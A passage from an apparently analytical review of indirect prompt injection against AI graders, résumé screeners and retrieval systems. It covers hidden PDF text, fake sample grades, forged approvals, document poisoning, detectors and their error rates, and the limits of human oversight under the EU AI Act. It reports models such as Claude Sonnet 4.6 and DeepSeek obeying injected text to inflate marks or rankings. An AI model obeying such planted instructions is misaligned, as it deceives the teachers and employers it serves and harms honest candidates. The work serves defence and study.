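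The argument is also weaker for grading than for email. An employee's email may contain a genuine approval, but a student has no authority over their own mark, so a grader could ignore anything an essay says about marks and almost never wrong an honest student. Getting models to do this reliably is difficult. In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li and colleagues tested an attack that imitated the sample grades teachers often supply to show a model how to mark. Even with an added warning in the grading prompt, it raised 40% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores, while the two more obvious attacks raised 3–4%. The fake samples were inside a student's answer, where real ones never appear, so separating the answer better from the teacher's material could in principle stop this attack.

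Google assumes that some attacks will get through. *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* states that "no detector catches every injection attempt", and describes fixed rules on which links Gemini may open and a separate check that prompts the user to confirm high-impact actions. These defenses make sense for an agent that could leak someone's emails, but they offer much less protection against a slanted summary or an inflated mark, because there may be no suspicious link to block or action to confirm.

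For those, it is better for the model to tell the user what it found and let her decide, as both assistants did with the sixth problem. The trade-off in the proof applies to an agent that has to decide alone, whereas a model that can ask the head of department can find out whether the refund was approved. But the model has to detect that something needs checking, and the forged approval succeeded because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had stopped treating it as suspect.

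## Checking the document instead of the output

A hidden instruction stays in the document whether a model follows, ignores or reports it, so software can look for it before any model reads the document. White text on a white page has few innocent explanations, whereas the comment accompanying an inflated grade of 9 may contain nothing odd. Most of the evidence on this approach directly measures how well software finds such text. Two studies also asked people to find misleading source texts, but this is only indirect evidence about whether they would notice a manipulated output.

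### What the page shows and what software extracts

A PDF stores the instructions for drawing a page separately from the information that software uses to extract its text, and the PDF standard doesn't require the two to agree. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 ways in which they can differ. Each of the seven commercial AI services they tested was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of them. In some cases nothing on the page is hidden, but the words that software extracts differ from the ones a person reads. Comparing the page with the extracted text could catch these cases, which a search for white text would miss.

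Many systems turn a PDF into plain text before they check it, which throws away the size, colour and position of each word. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tested how much this matters on 29,322 computer-generated PDFs, a third of which contained hidden instructions. A detector that used both the words and the PDF's structure found 971 of the 973 injected files in the test set and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones. PromptGuard, a general-purpose detector from Meta that received only the extracted text, found about a quarter of the injected files.

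The comparison favours the first detector because it had trained on files from the same generator as the test files. Another detector, which used only the words in each file, got a perfect score by recognising phrases that the generator inserted. Real injections wouldn't contain those phrases, so a detector can score well on artificial files and still miss real injections.

### One résumé, step by step

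*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* describes two detectors that the hiring platform hireEZ now uses. An applicant's résumé might show a retail job and basic SQL, while a line of white text at the foot of the page adds Python and cloud architecture.

The first detector checks the size of each piece of text, its colour against the background and how much of it shows on the page. It flags the white line and sends only that line to a language model, which decides whether it looks like an attempt to manipulate the screening or an accident, such as a leftover watermark. Only about 2% of résumés need this second step, so the average check takes 1.35 seconds and costs a hundredth of a cent.

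The second detector makes a picture of each page and extracts the text separately. It gives both to a model that can read images and asks which text is missing from the picture. Python and cloud architecture are in the text but not in the picture, so the detector flags the résumé. This takes about 25 seconds and costs 1.3 cents.

Both detectors also identify the suspicious line, which gives the recruiter something to ask the applicant about.

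### What hireEZ found in real résumés

Researchers usually report a detector's performance with three figures:

precision = real injections flagged ÷ all documents flagged

recall = real injections flagged ÷ all real injections

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector that flags everything has perfect recall and terrible precision. F1 is high only if both are high.

The researchers compared hireEZ's two detectors on 62,029 résumés. Of the 517 résumés that both detectors flagged, the researchers checked 100 by hand, and all 100 contained deliberately hidden text. When only one detector flagged a résumé, the first was right 60% of the time and the second 48%. Overall precision was 86.1% for the first and 92.7% for the second. The first detector's false alarms included decorative text and fragments of watermarks. The second sometimes flagged plainly visible text as missing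 from the page.

Recall is much less certain, because measuring it would require reading the 61,151 résumés that neither detector flagged. The researchers read 100 of them, found no hidden text and concluded that misses were probably rare. But finding none in 100 is compatible with hidden text in up to about 3% of the unflagged résumés. At 3%, the detectors would have missed about 1,800 résumés, more than twice the roughly 720 real cases they found.

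The researchers then ran the first detector on all 196,682 résumés in their two datasets, and it flagged 2,030, or about 1%. They call this a conservative lower bound. But if 14% of the flags were false, the detector found real cases in only about 0.9% of the résumés, and any cases it missed would raise the true share.

Hidden instructions to the AI made up only 9.5% of the flagged cases in one dataset and 4.3% in the other, or about 140 résumés in total, one in every 1,400 examined. The rest hid content such as skills and work experience. Applicants were already hiding such content in 2019, presumably to fool software that matched keywords. This content isn't indirect prompt injection as defined here, because it doesn't contain instructions, but it can mislead a recruiter just as badly.

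Duke University announced that the numbers had risen sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. But the share of résumés with hidden text fell from around 1.5% to 1.0% in the dataset that covers that period. The sevenfold rise therefore probably refers to the number of cases, which grew because hireEZ received more résumés. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, cautioned that some applicants may have used templates without knowing that they contained hidden text. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask the applicant about the text, but it doesn't prove cheating.

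General-purpose detectors did badly on a test set of 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 0.583 | 0.070 | 0.125 |
| PromptGuard | 0.455 | 0.050 | 0.090 |
| DataSentinel | 0.009 | 0.870 | 0.018 |

PromptArmor, a research method that shares its name with a security company, found only seven of the 100. DataSentinel found 87, but only by flagging roughly 9,700 of the 10,000 résumés. These detectors read the extracted text, where a hidden list of skills looks like any other. The researchers chose the 100 résumés from those that both of hireEZ's own detectors had already flagged, so the test can't show how much better hireEZ's detectors are.

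### Two other tools

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a tool that first looks for passages resembling instructions to an AI. It then turns that part of the page into an image, runs optical character recognition (OCR) on it and flags any words in the passage that OCR doesn't find. Reviewers who exposed hidden text by converting papers from PDF to Word did a rough version of this by hand. An article that openly quotes an injection shouldn't trigger the tool, though it would trigger a simple phrase search.

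Murray ran PhantomLint on all 3,257 still-available papers that ICML accepted in 2025. It flagged three, all wrongly, because the OCR software had misread foreign letters or very small print. The false alarm rate was only 0.09%, but the precision was zero. Murray had chosen these papers because the organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers. Authors may have removed the instructions before publication, or PhantomLint may have missed them.

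PhantomLint also found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that Murray collected. But Murray found many of these by searching the web for phrases similar to those the tool looks for, so the result probably overstates its recall. PhantomLint took 68 seconds per paper, or about 62 hours for the whole conference on one laptop, which is short compared with the months a conference spends on reviewing. A conference that also plants its own markers should run the check before adding them, because the tool may flag them.

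*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) reports a test of a detection tool on 104 artificial résumés. The tool flagged 68 of the 72 résumés with injections (a recall of 0.944) and none of the 32 clean ones (a precision of 1.000). With so few clean résumés, this result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 9%. Barach wrote the injections as well as the detector, and the tool doesn't yet read PDFs, the format of the résumés in hireEZ's study.

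All four injections that ResumeShield missed were in plain view. Barach sees a dilemma for applicants, since software can find hidden text and a recruiter can notice a visible instruction to an AI. This is a good argument for using both checks, but it only works for text that looks like an instruction, and a false claim to have ten years' experience with Python looks like any other line on a résumé.

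False alarms affect real people, so Barach recommends having a person review flagged résumés instead of rejecting them automatically. How much work this creates depends on the kind of check. Liu and Ming ran their scanner on 4,722 published academic papers and found signs of hidden text in only 0.11% of them, but unusual font data in 6.81%, or more than 300 papers. The scanner took less than 0.3 seconds per paper, compared with over 20 seconds for OCR, but someone would still have to review the flagged papers.

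### Influence in plain view

When the misleading text is visible, like the false refund policy in Zhang and colleagues' study, the page and the extracted text match, so comparing them doesn't expose it. Someone has to recognise that the content itself is wrong, and people have found this hard even when asked to look.

In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked two PhD candidates in medicine to find "poisoned" texts in a set of 200. The poisoned texts were written to mislead an AI system that looks up information in them. When 20 of the 200 were poisoned, the candidates' average F1 was 0.49, about what a reader would get by flagging 17 texts and being right about nine. When only two were poisoned, the average fell to 0.09, about what a reader would get by finding one of them and wrongly flagging 20 others.

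F1 could have fallen even if the readers stayed equally attentive, although people do tend to miss more when targets are rare. One reader flagged 17 texts, nine of them correctly, which meant finding 45% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagging 4.4% of the others. At those same rates, with only two poisoned texts to find, that reader's F1 would drop to about 0.15 because false alarms would outnumber real finds. The gap between that figure and the observed F1 is too small to interpret with two readers and two poisoned texts.

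A larger study found that people spot clumsy poisoning much more often than fluent poisoning. In *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026), ten people with experience in language research rated how suspicious 600 documents seemed. They flagged 83.3% and 56.7% of the documents produced by two older methods, which often read badly. They flagged 14.7% of the fluent poisoned documents, compared with 7.3% of harmless ones.

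The last two figures are 22 and 11 documents out of 150 of each kind, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p ≈ 0.064). Readers may be somewhat able to tell fluent poisoned documents from harmless ones, but they missed about 85% of the poisoned ones. They might have caught more by checking the documents' claims against other sources, but they only judged whether each document seemed suspicious.

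### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Recruiters are not usually thought to need protection from the ordinary persuasion in a cover letter. An instruction addressed to the recruiter's AI assistant is different, even when the text is visible, because it tries to influence the assistant instead of giving the recruiter a reason to hire the applicant.

False claims are harder to classify. Barach treats a visible lie on a résumé as a problem of truthfulness, not injection, because the model is evaluating the claim as it should. Zhang and colleagues count a false statement as an attack if its author has no authority over the matter. These positions are compatible for most résumés, since applicants are entitled to describe their own experience, though not to lie about it. But an applicant has no authority over the employer's requirements, so falsely writing that the employer has waived the degree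 requirement would count as an attack under Zhang and colleagues' definition. The recruiter can check that claim against the employer's own rules.

Text can also mislead without containing anything false. In *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), researchers planted documents that argued for one side of a public debate, and had people check whether sources supported the factual claims in a sample of 252 documents. People may not even agree on what makes an answer fair. When two people in the same study compared 50 pairs of answers, they agreed on which was better overall only 60% of the time.

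One sensible place to draw the line is where the reader can no longer tell who is making the claim. If she reads a hotel's own website, she knows to discount the praise. If an assistant repeats the praise without naming the hotel as the source, she may take it for an independent judgement. She may make the same mistake if one company publishes ten pages that appear to come from different reviewers. A summary that names its sources would help with the hotel's praise, but not with the ten pages.

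### Running the model again on a cleaned copy

A teacher who finds a hidden line can delete it and ask the model to grade the work again. If the mark falls from 9 to 5, the line probably changed the result. She could not have learned this just by finding the line. Barach used the same idea to score attacks in ResumeShield's benchmark. One way for an attack to count as successful was to raise a résumé's score by more than 10 points out of 100 compared with the same résumé without the injection.

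To check every essay this way, a school would need cleaning software. *PISanitizer* (2025) says this software must remove the injected text, work quickly and keep the content that the model needs. Speed is the easiest requirement to meet. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), cleaning web text typically added 31 milliseconds to a process that took about a second. Running the model twice costs more than cleaning, roughly doubling the bill.

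Cleaning often fails, though. In *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026), PromptArmor did worst of the three methods tested, and models still followed injected passages 66.3% of the time on average after it had cleaned the text. If the hidden line survives the cleaning, the model may give a 9 both times, and the teacher would take the matching grades as a sign that the mark is sound.

The marks can also differ for innocent reasons. A model may give the same essay a 5 on one run and a 6 on the next, and cleaning can remove something the student needed for a good mark. Grading each version several times would separate chance from a real effect, but it would cost several times as much. And if the hidden line doesn't affect the model's grading, both marks will be a 5 and the comparison won't reveal that the student tried to cheat.

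A picture of the page may be the safest cleaned copy to give the model, because it leaves out text that isn't visible. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against mismatches between the page and the extracted text, if the service applies it consistently. Google's Gemini web chat appeared to work this way with shorter files and was vulnerable to none of their 25 mismatches. With a much longer file, it apparently switched to extracted text without telling the user, and was vulnerable to 21. Liu and Ming suspect it switched to limit costs, since processing pictures becomes more expensive with every page.

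### Looking for odd patterns

Comparing outputs can expose a problem even when nobody knows which text to remove. If an assistant answers a question from five web pages, software can have the model answer from each page separately and take the majority answer. Qian found that this reduced the success rate of poisoned documents from 57.5% to 38.2%, but took five times as long. With ten pages, the rate fell to 31.4%, but it took ten times as long. The method also assumes that most of the pages aren't poisoned, and it can reject a correct answer that appears on only one page.

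*Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) describes a related approach that aims to detect a poisoned document from the unusual summary it produces. For each question, the model summarises up to ten different combinations of sources, and software measures each summary's meaning and the model's uncertainty and internal activity. This needs no list of suspicious phrases, but it requires many extra summaries for one answer.

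An exam board already has hundreds of outputs, so it can look for patterns without running the model again. But a few cheats barely change the overall figures. If five students out of 500 each gain four marks from a hidden line, the average mark rises by only 0.04. A large group using the same trick would be easier to see, but a change of model or an unusually strong year could also raise marks, so the board would have to search the essays to find the cause.

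## What detection rates mean for decisions that rely on AI

The harm from manipulated outputs depends on the kind of decision as well as on how often people notice the manipulation. Five inflated marks barely change an exam board's average, but if the board gives scholarships to the ten students with the highest marks, the five students with inflated marks could receive half of them. The evidence on this is indirect, because most research on human oversight concerns ordinary errors by risk-scoring software, and nobody appears to have measured all the relevant rates in one workplace.

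### From a notice rate to missed cases

The calculation needs four rates:

- *p* is the share of documents that contain an injection.
- *s* is the share of those injections that the model obeys.
- *d* is the notice rate.
- *f* is the false alarm rate for clean outputs.

Multiplying *p* by *s* gives the share of outputs that are manipulated. Readers notice a share *d* of these and miss the rest, so:

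share of all outputs that are manipulated and pass unnoticed = *p·s*·(1 − *d*)

Readers correctly flag *p·s·d* of all outputs and wrongly flag (1 − *p·s*)·*f*. The chance that a flagged output really is manipulated is therefore:

*p·s·d* ÷ [*p·s·d* + (1 − *p·s*)·*f*]

Suppose a model assesses 10,000 job applications and recruiters read every assessment. If *p* is 1%, roughly the share of hireEZ's résumés with hidden text, then 100 applications contain an injection. The other values are assumptions: *s* is 20%, *f* is 2%, and *d* is either 10% or 80%. With *s* at 20%, the model obeys 20 of the 100 injections.

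| | Notice rate of 10% | Notice rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated outputs caught | 2 | 16 |
| Manipulated outputs missed | 18 | 4 |
| Clean outputs flagged | about 200 | about 200 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 1% | about 7% |

Even very observant recruiters would be wrong about most of the outputs they flagged, because nearly all outputs are clean. At a notice rate of 80%, they could wrongly flag no more than about one clean output in 600 if half their flags were to be right. At the lower notice rate, a flag still raises the chance of manipulation from 0.2% to 1%, which is enough to justify opening the file but not rejecting the applicant.

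The example may overstate the number of manipulated outputs. If *p* counts only hidden instructions, not hidden lists of skills, it is closer to 0.07%, and 10,000 applications would produce one or two manipulated outputs. The value of *s* could also be far lower with a leading model or higher with an old one.

It is also a simplification to assume that people notice a fixed share of manipulated outputs. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) warns that human review "isn't a fixed safety multiplier", because detection depends on how common errors are, on reviewers' workload and incentives, and on the information they receive. Recruiters who caught 80% of manipulated outputs in a training exercise full of them would probably catch a smaller share at work if only one output in 500 were manipulated.

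### How a shortlist concentrates the problem

Even if only 18 cases in 10,000 (0.18%) are missed, they can take up much of the shortlist. Suppose the employer interviews the 50 applicants with the highest scores, and all 18 are among them. People who cheated would then get 36% of the interviews, even though over 99.8% of the AI assessments were sound.

That is the worst case. If only half of the 18 scored highly enough, they would fill 18% of the shortlist. If the employer interviewed 500 people, all 18 would make up only 3.6% of them.

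Selection also makes manipulated outputs easier to find. If recruiters reviewed only the top 50 assessments, in the worst case all 20 manipulated ones would be among them. With a notice rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 2%, the recruiters would still catch two and miss 18. But they would wrongly flag fewer than one of the other 30 on average, so about three quarters of their flags would be right. With only 50 files, they could also check each one for hidden text and read each résumé without the AI's comments.

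A model that obeys an injection doesn't always rank the applicant first. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* had two models rank pools of ten invented candidates for an IT support job. When all ten had five years' experience and one résumé contained an injection, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that candidate up by about 4.2 places on average. A candidate who starts at a random position can gain at most 4.5 places on average, so the candidate with the injection usually finished first or close to it. GPT-4o-mini moved the candidate up by 0.6 places when the injection was a sentence of praise and 2.4 when it was a direct command.

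The researchers also tested pools in which half the candidates had ten years' experience and half had five. They concluded that an injection can occasionally lift a less experienced candidate above a more experienced one. With DeepSeek, this seems to have been routine, since a direct command raised less experienced candidates by an average of 6.5 places. Five candidates in a pool of ten can't start with an average position worse than eighth, so the less experienced candidates must have finished at 1.5 or better on average.

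Extra human review of borderline cases, which the paper recommends, could catch a cheat who had barely made a shortlist. But DeepSeek put many of the cheats at the top, where that review would miss them.

### When many applicants cheat

The gain shrinks when several candidates use an injection, because they compete with each other. If a model always ranked the *k* cheats in a pool of ten above everyone else, each would gain on average:

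(10 − *k*) ÷ 2 places

One cheating candidate would gain 4.5 places, five would gain 2.5 each, and ten would gain nothing. The gains with DeepSeek fell even faster, and almost none of the injections improved a candidate's rank once about eight in ten résumés contained one. The model probably gave the injected text less weight when most résumés contained it, since competition alone would still have left the cheating candidates two honest ones to overtake.

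The paper describes screening as more resilient when many candidates cheat. The average cheat does gain less, but the shortlist can still get worse. Suppose *p* rises to 10% in the example with 10,000 applications, and the other rates stay the same. Then 180 applicants with manipulated assessments go unnoticed and compete for 50 interview places. If the model ranks them all above the honest applicants, no honest applicant gets an interview, even though only 28% of these cheats do.

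The study used one job and treated years of experience as the only difference in quality. It did not model shortlists or human review, so it can't show how many of these candidates an employer would have interviewed.

### Pass marks and panels

When an exam has a fixed pass mark, unnoticed cheats don't take places from other candidates. If 8,000 of 10,000 students pass honestly, 18 unnoticed cheats make up only about 0.2% of all passes. The people harmed are those who later rely on the qualification, such as a nurse's patients. However, a hidden instruction may need to add only one point for a failing student to pass, and a teacher is less likely to question that than a jump to the top band. If the board lets only a fixed number of students pass, the exam is effectively a ranking, and cheats can again take places from honest candidates.

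Averaging several reviewers' scores dilutes a single manipulated one. Suppose three reviewers would each give a paper 5 out of 10, but one of them copies a manipulated 9 from a chatbot. The average rises to 6.3, while the median (the middle score) stays at 5. The other reviewers might also question the 9.

A hidden instruction in a paper can affect every reviewer who gives that paper to a model. If a paper has three reviewers and two of them copy a manipulated score of 9 from the model, the median score is also 9. If each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of copying a manipulated score, there is a 49% chance that at least one score is manipulated and a 10% chance that at least two are.

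If a conference averages its reviewers' scores, adding reviewers doesn't reduce the gain an author can expect from hidden instructions. When each reviewer has a 20% chance of giving four extra points, the expected gain is 0.8 points whether there are three reviewers or thirty. Using the median gives better protection as long as most reviewers form their own judgement.

### The cost of catching more

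A reader can always catch more manipulated outputs by flagging more of everything. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of mistake:

expected cost per output = cost of a miss × *p·s*·(1 − *d*) + cost of a false alarm × (1 − *p·s*)·*f*

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example in which AI models, not people, checked a set of items, half of which were flawed. When the models also saw a detailed record of how each item had been produced, the share of flawed items they missed fell from 1.4% to zero, but the share of sound items they wrongly flagged rose from 39% to 60%. For 1,000 items, that is seven fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, or 15 more false alarms for each miss avoided.

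A company might accept that trade if the errors were serious. But a check that does well in a balanced test can be useless when manipulation is rare. If only one item in 500 were flawed, as in the hiring example, the same change would cause about 7,500 false alarms for each miss avoided.

The paper also reports that a simple change, labelling each piece of evidence with the option it described, cut false alarms by up to 32 percentage points. Software that compares job applicants could show which résumé each claim came from, which would also help a recruiter check the claim.

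### What the law requires of a human overseer

In the hiring example, requiring a person to approve every assessment stops two of the 20 manipulated ones. The value of that approval depends on how often reviewers notice manipulation, which few organisations know. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on using AI agents in businesses, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state as an assumption. It also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone.

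The EU's AI Act will legally require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in hiring and in critical areas of education, according to *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025). The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limitations, detect anomalies, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. Developers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, so one teacher can approve an exam mark alone.

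The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed it for employment and education systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

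An overseer with every power in Article 14 could still approve the inflated 9, because the comment fits the mark and she would see no anomaly.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the law requires developers to enable awareness of automation bias but doesn't require anyone to prevent the bias. They also argue that the law divides responsibility badly, because the duty falls on the developer while the school or employer appoints the overseers and controls many of the conditions that make people rely too much on AI. Enforcement would also be difficult, because to prove that a teacher relied too heavily on the AI's grade, a regulator would need to know what grade the essay deserved, and honest assessors may disagree about that.

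*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* contrasts using a checklist with testing whether oversight works. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that an employer had trained its recruiters and given them an override button without learning that they missed nine in ten manipulated outputs. A test has to be fairly large to estimate the notice rate precisely. If an employer planted 20 manipulated outputs and its recruiters caught two, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. With 200 planted outputs and 20 catches, the range would narrow to about 6–15%.

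### Does human oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Some scholars think ineffective human sign-off is worse than none. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents and found that the policies rely on people to oversee algorithms, which most research suggests people can't do reliably. Green argues that such policies give false reassurance, which helps governments adopt faulty systems and shifts the blame to front-line staff.

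Green gives the example of a man in Detroit who was wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A university could similarly blame a teacher for approving a mark that hidden instructions had changed, even though the university had chosen a cheap model and given her three minutes per essay.

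Green also identifies a dilemma in a Wisconsin court ruling. The court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, but upheld one sentence by reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. If the score can't change the sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the judge's discretion no longer protects the defendant from a bad score. Teachers face a similar dilemma, since an AI's mark saves them time only if they rely on it.

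The best evidence against Green's view comes from staff who caught a system's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied call workers who decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. Some of the risk scores they saw were wrong. The workers still investigated around 30% of the cases with the lowest scores, and they avoided many errors by using other information. Green mentions this evidence but cites other studies in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also describes the research as mixed.

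The call workers had information that didn't come from the risk score. A teacher who reads the essay likewise has information besides the AI's grade, but a recruiter who reads only the AI's summary has nothing to compare it with. The call workers also faced accidental errors, not deliberate ones.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) accepts that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, but argues that well-designed oversight can work. It lists spotting malicious manipulation among an overseer's tasks, and says that success depends on whether errors are detectable and whether the overseer can recognise and correct them. By that standard, even a diligent teacher provides poor oversight by reading a plausible comment beside an inflated mark. *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary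 of guidance from the EU's data protection supervisor, says that overseers need all the information necessary to evaluate a decision. For an essay, that should include the text the model received as well as the page the teacher sees.

Gaube and colleagues also recommend having other people monitor results over time, which would reduce the burden on individual reviewers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approving every decision turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many. Even one minute on each of 10,000 applications would add up to 167 hours.

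Green proposes that government agencies justify their use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval before using it. A university could adopt a simpler version by measuring how often its teachers notice manipulated marks and how often they raise false alarms, and publishing the results before letting an AI suggest marks. If it couldn't show that teachers caught manipulated marks, it would have to rely on other protections or leave the AI out of grading.

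### Who can appeal

Appeals can correct some mistakes, but they help the victims of false accusations more than the victims of missed manipulation. A student whose teacher accuses her of hiding an instruction can dispute the accusation, but an honest applicant who loses an interview to a cheat gets an ordinary rejection and has no reason to appeal. In the hiring example, up to 18 people could be in that position, and neither they nor the employer would know.

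*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) explains that EU data protection law treats human intervention as a safeguard for certain fully automated decisions it permits. But if a recruiter formally makes the decision, it may not count as fully automated, even if she nearly always follows the AI, so the safeguard may not apply. Green notes that some official guidance tries to close this loophole by treating decisions as automated when people agree with the system too often.

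A falsely accused student can lose a grade or a place at university. The accusation is hardest to answer when the only evidence is a strange output, because the student didn't write the AI's comment and can't explain why it sounds odd. If the accusation is about a particular line in her file, she may be able to show that the line came from a template or that, as at NeurIPS, someone else put it there.

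Checking the file for hidden instructions before accusing anyone would clear most innocent applicants. Of the roughly 200 clean outputs that recruiters flag in the example, only one or two would come from applications containing an injection that the model had ignored. The recruiters could drop nearly all the others without contacting the applicants. The check wouldn't settle cases where the suspicious text is in plain view, such as a doubtful claim about experience.

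Checking only some applicants for hidden text can be unfair even if every accusation is correct. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* found that the use of hidden text varied with applicants' demographics, industries and job functions. If an employer searched only the groups with higher rates, it would miss cheats in other groups and expose honest members of the searched groups to more false alarms. File-checking software costs so little that the employer could check everyone.

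If an employer finds a manipulated assessment after choosing its shortlist, removing the candidate who cheated doesn't help the person who lost the place. The employer can offer that person an interview only if it has kept the original files and scores and the job is still open.
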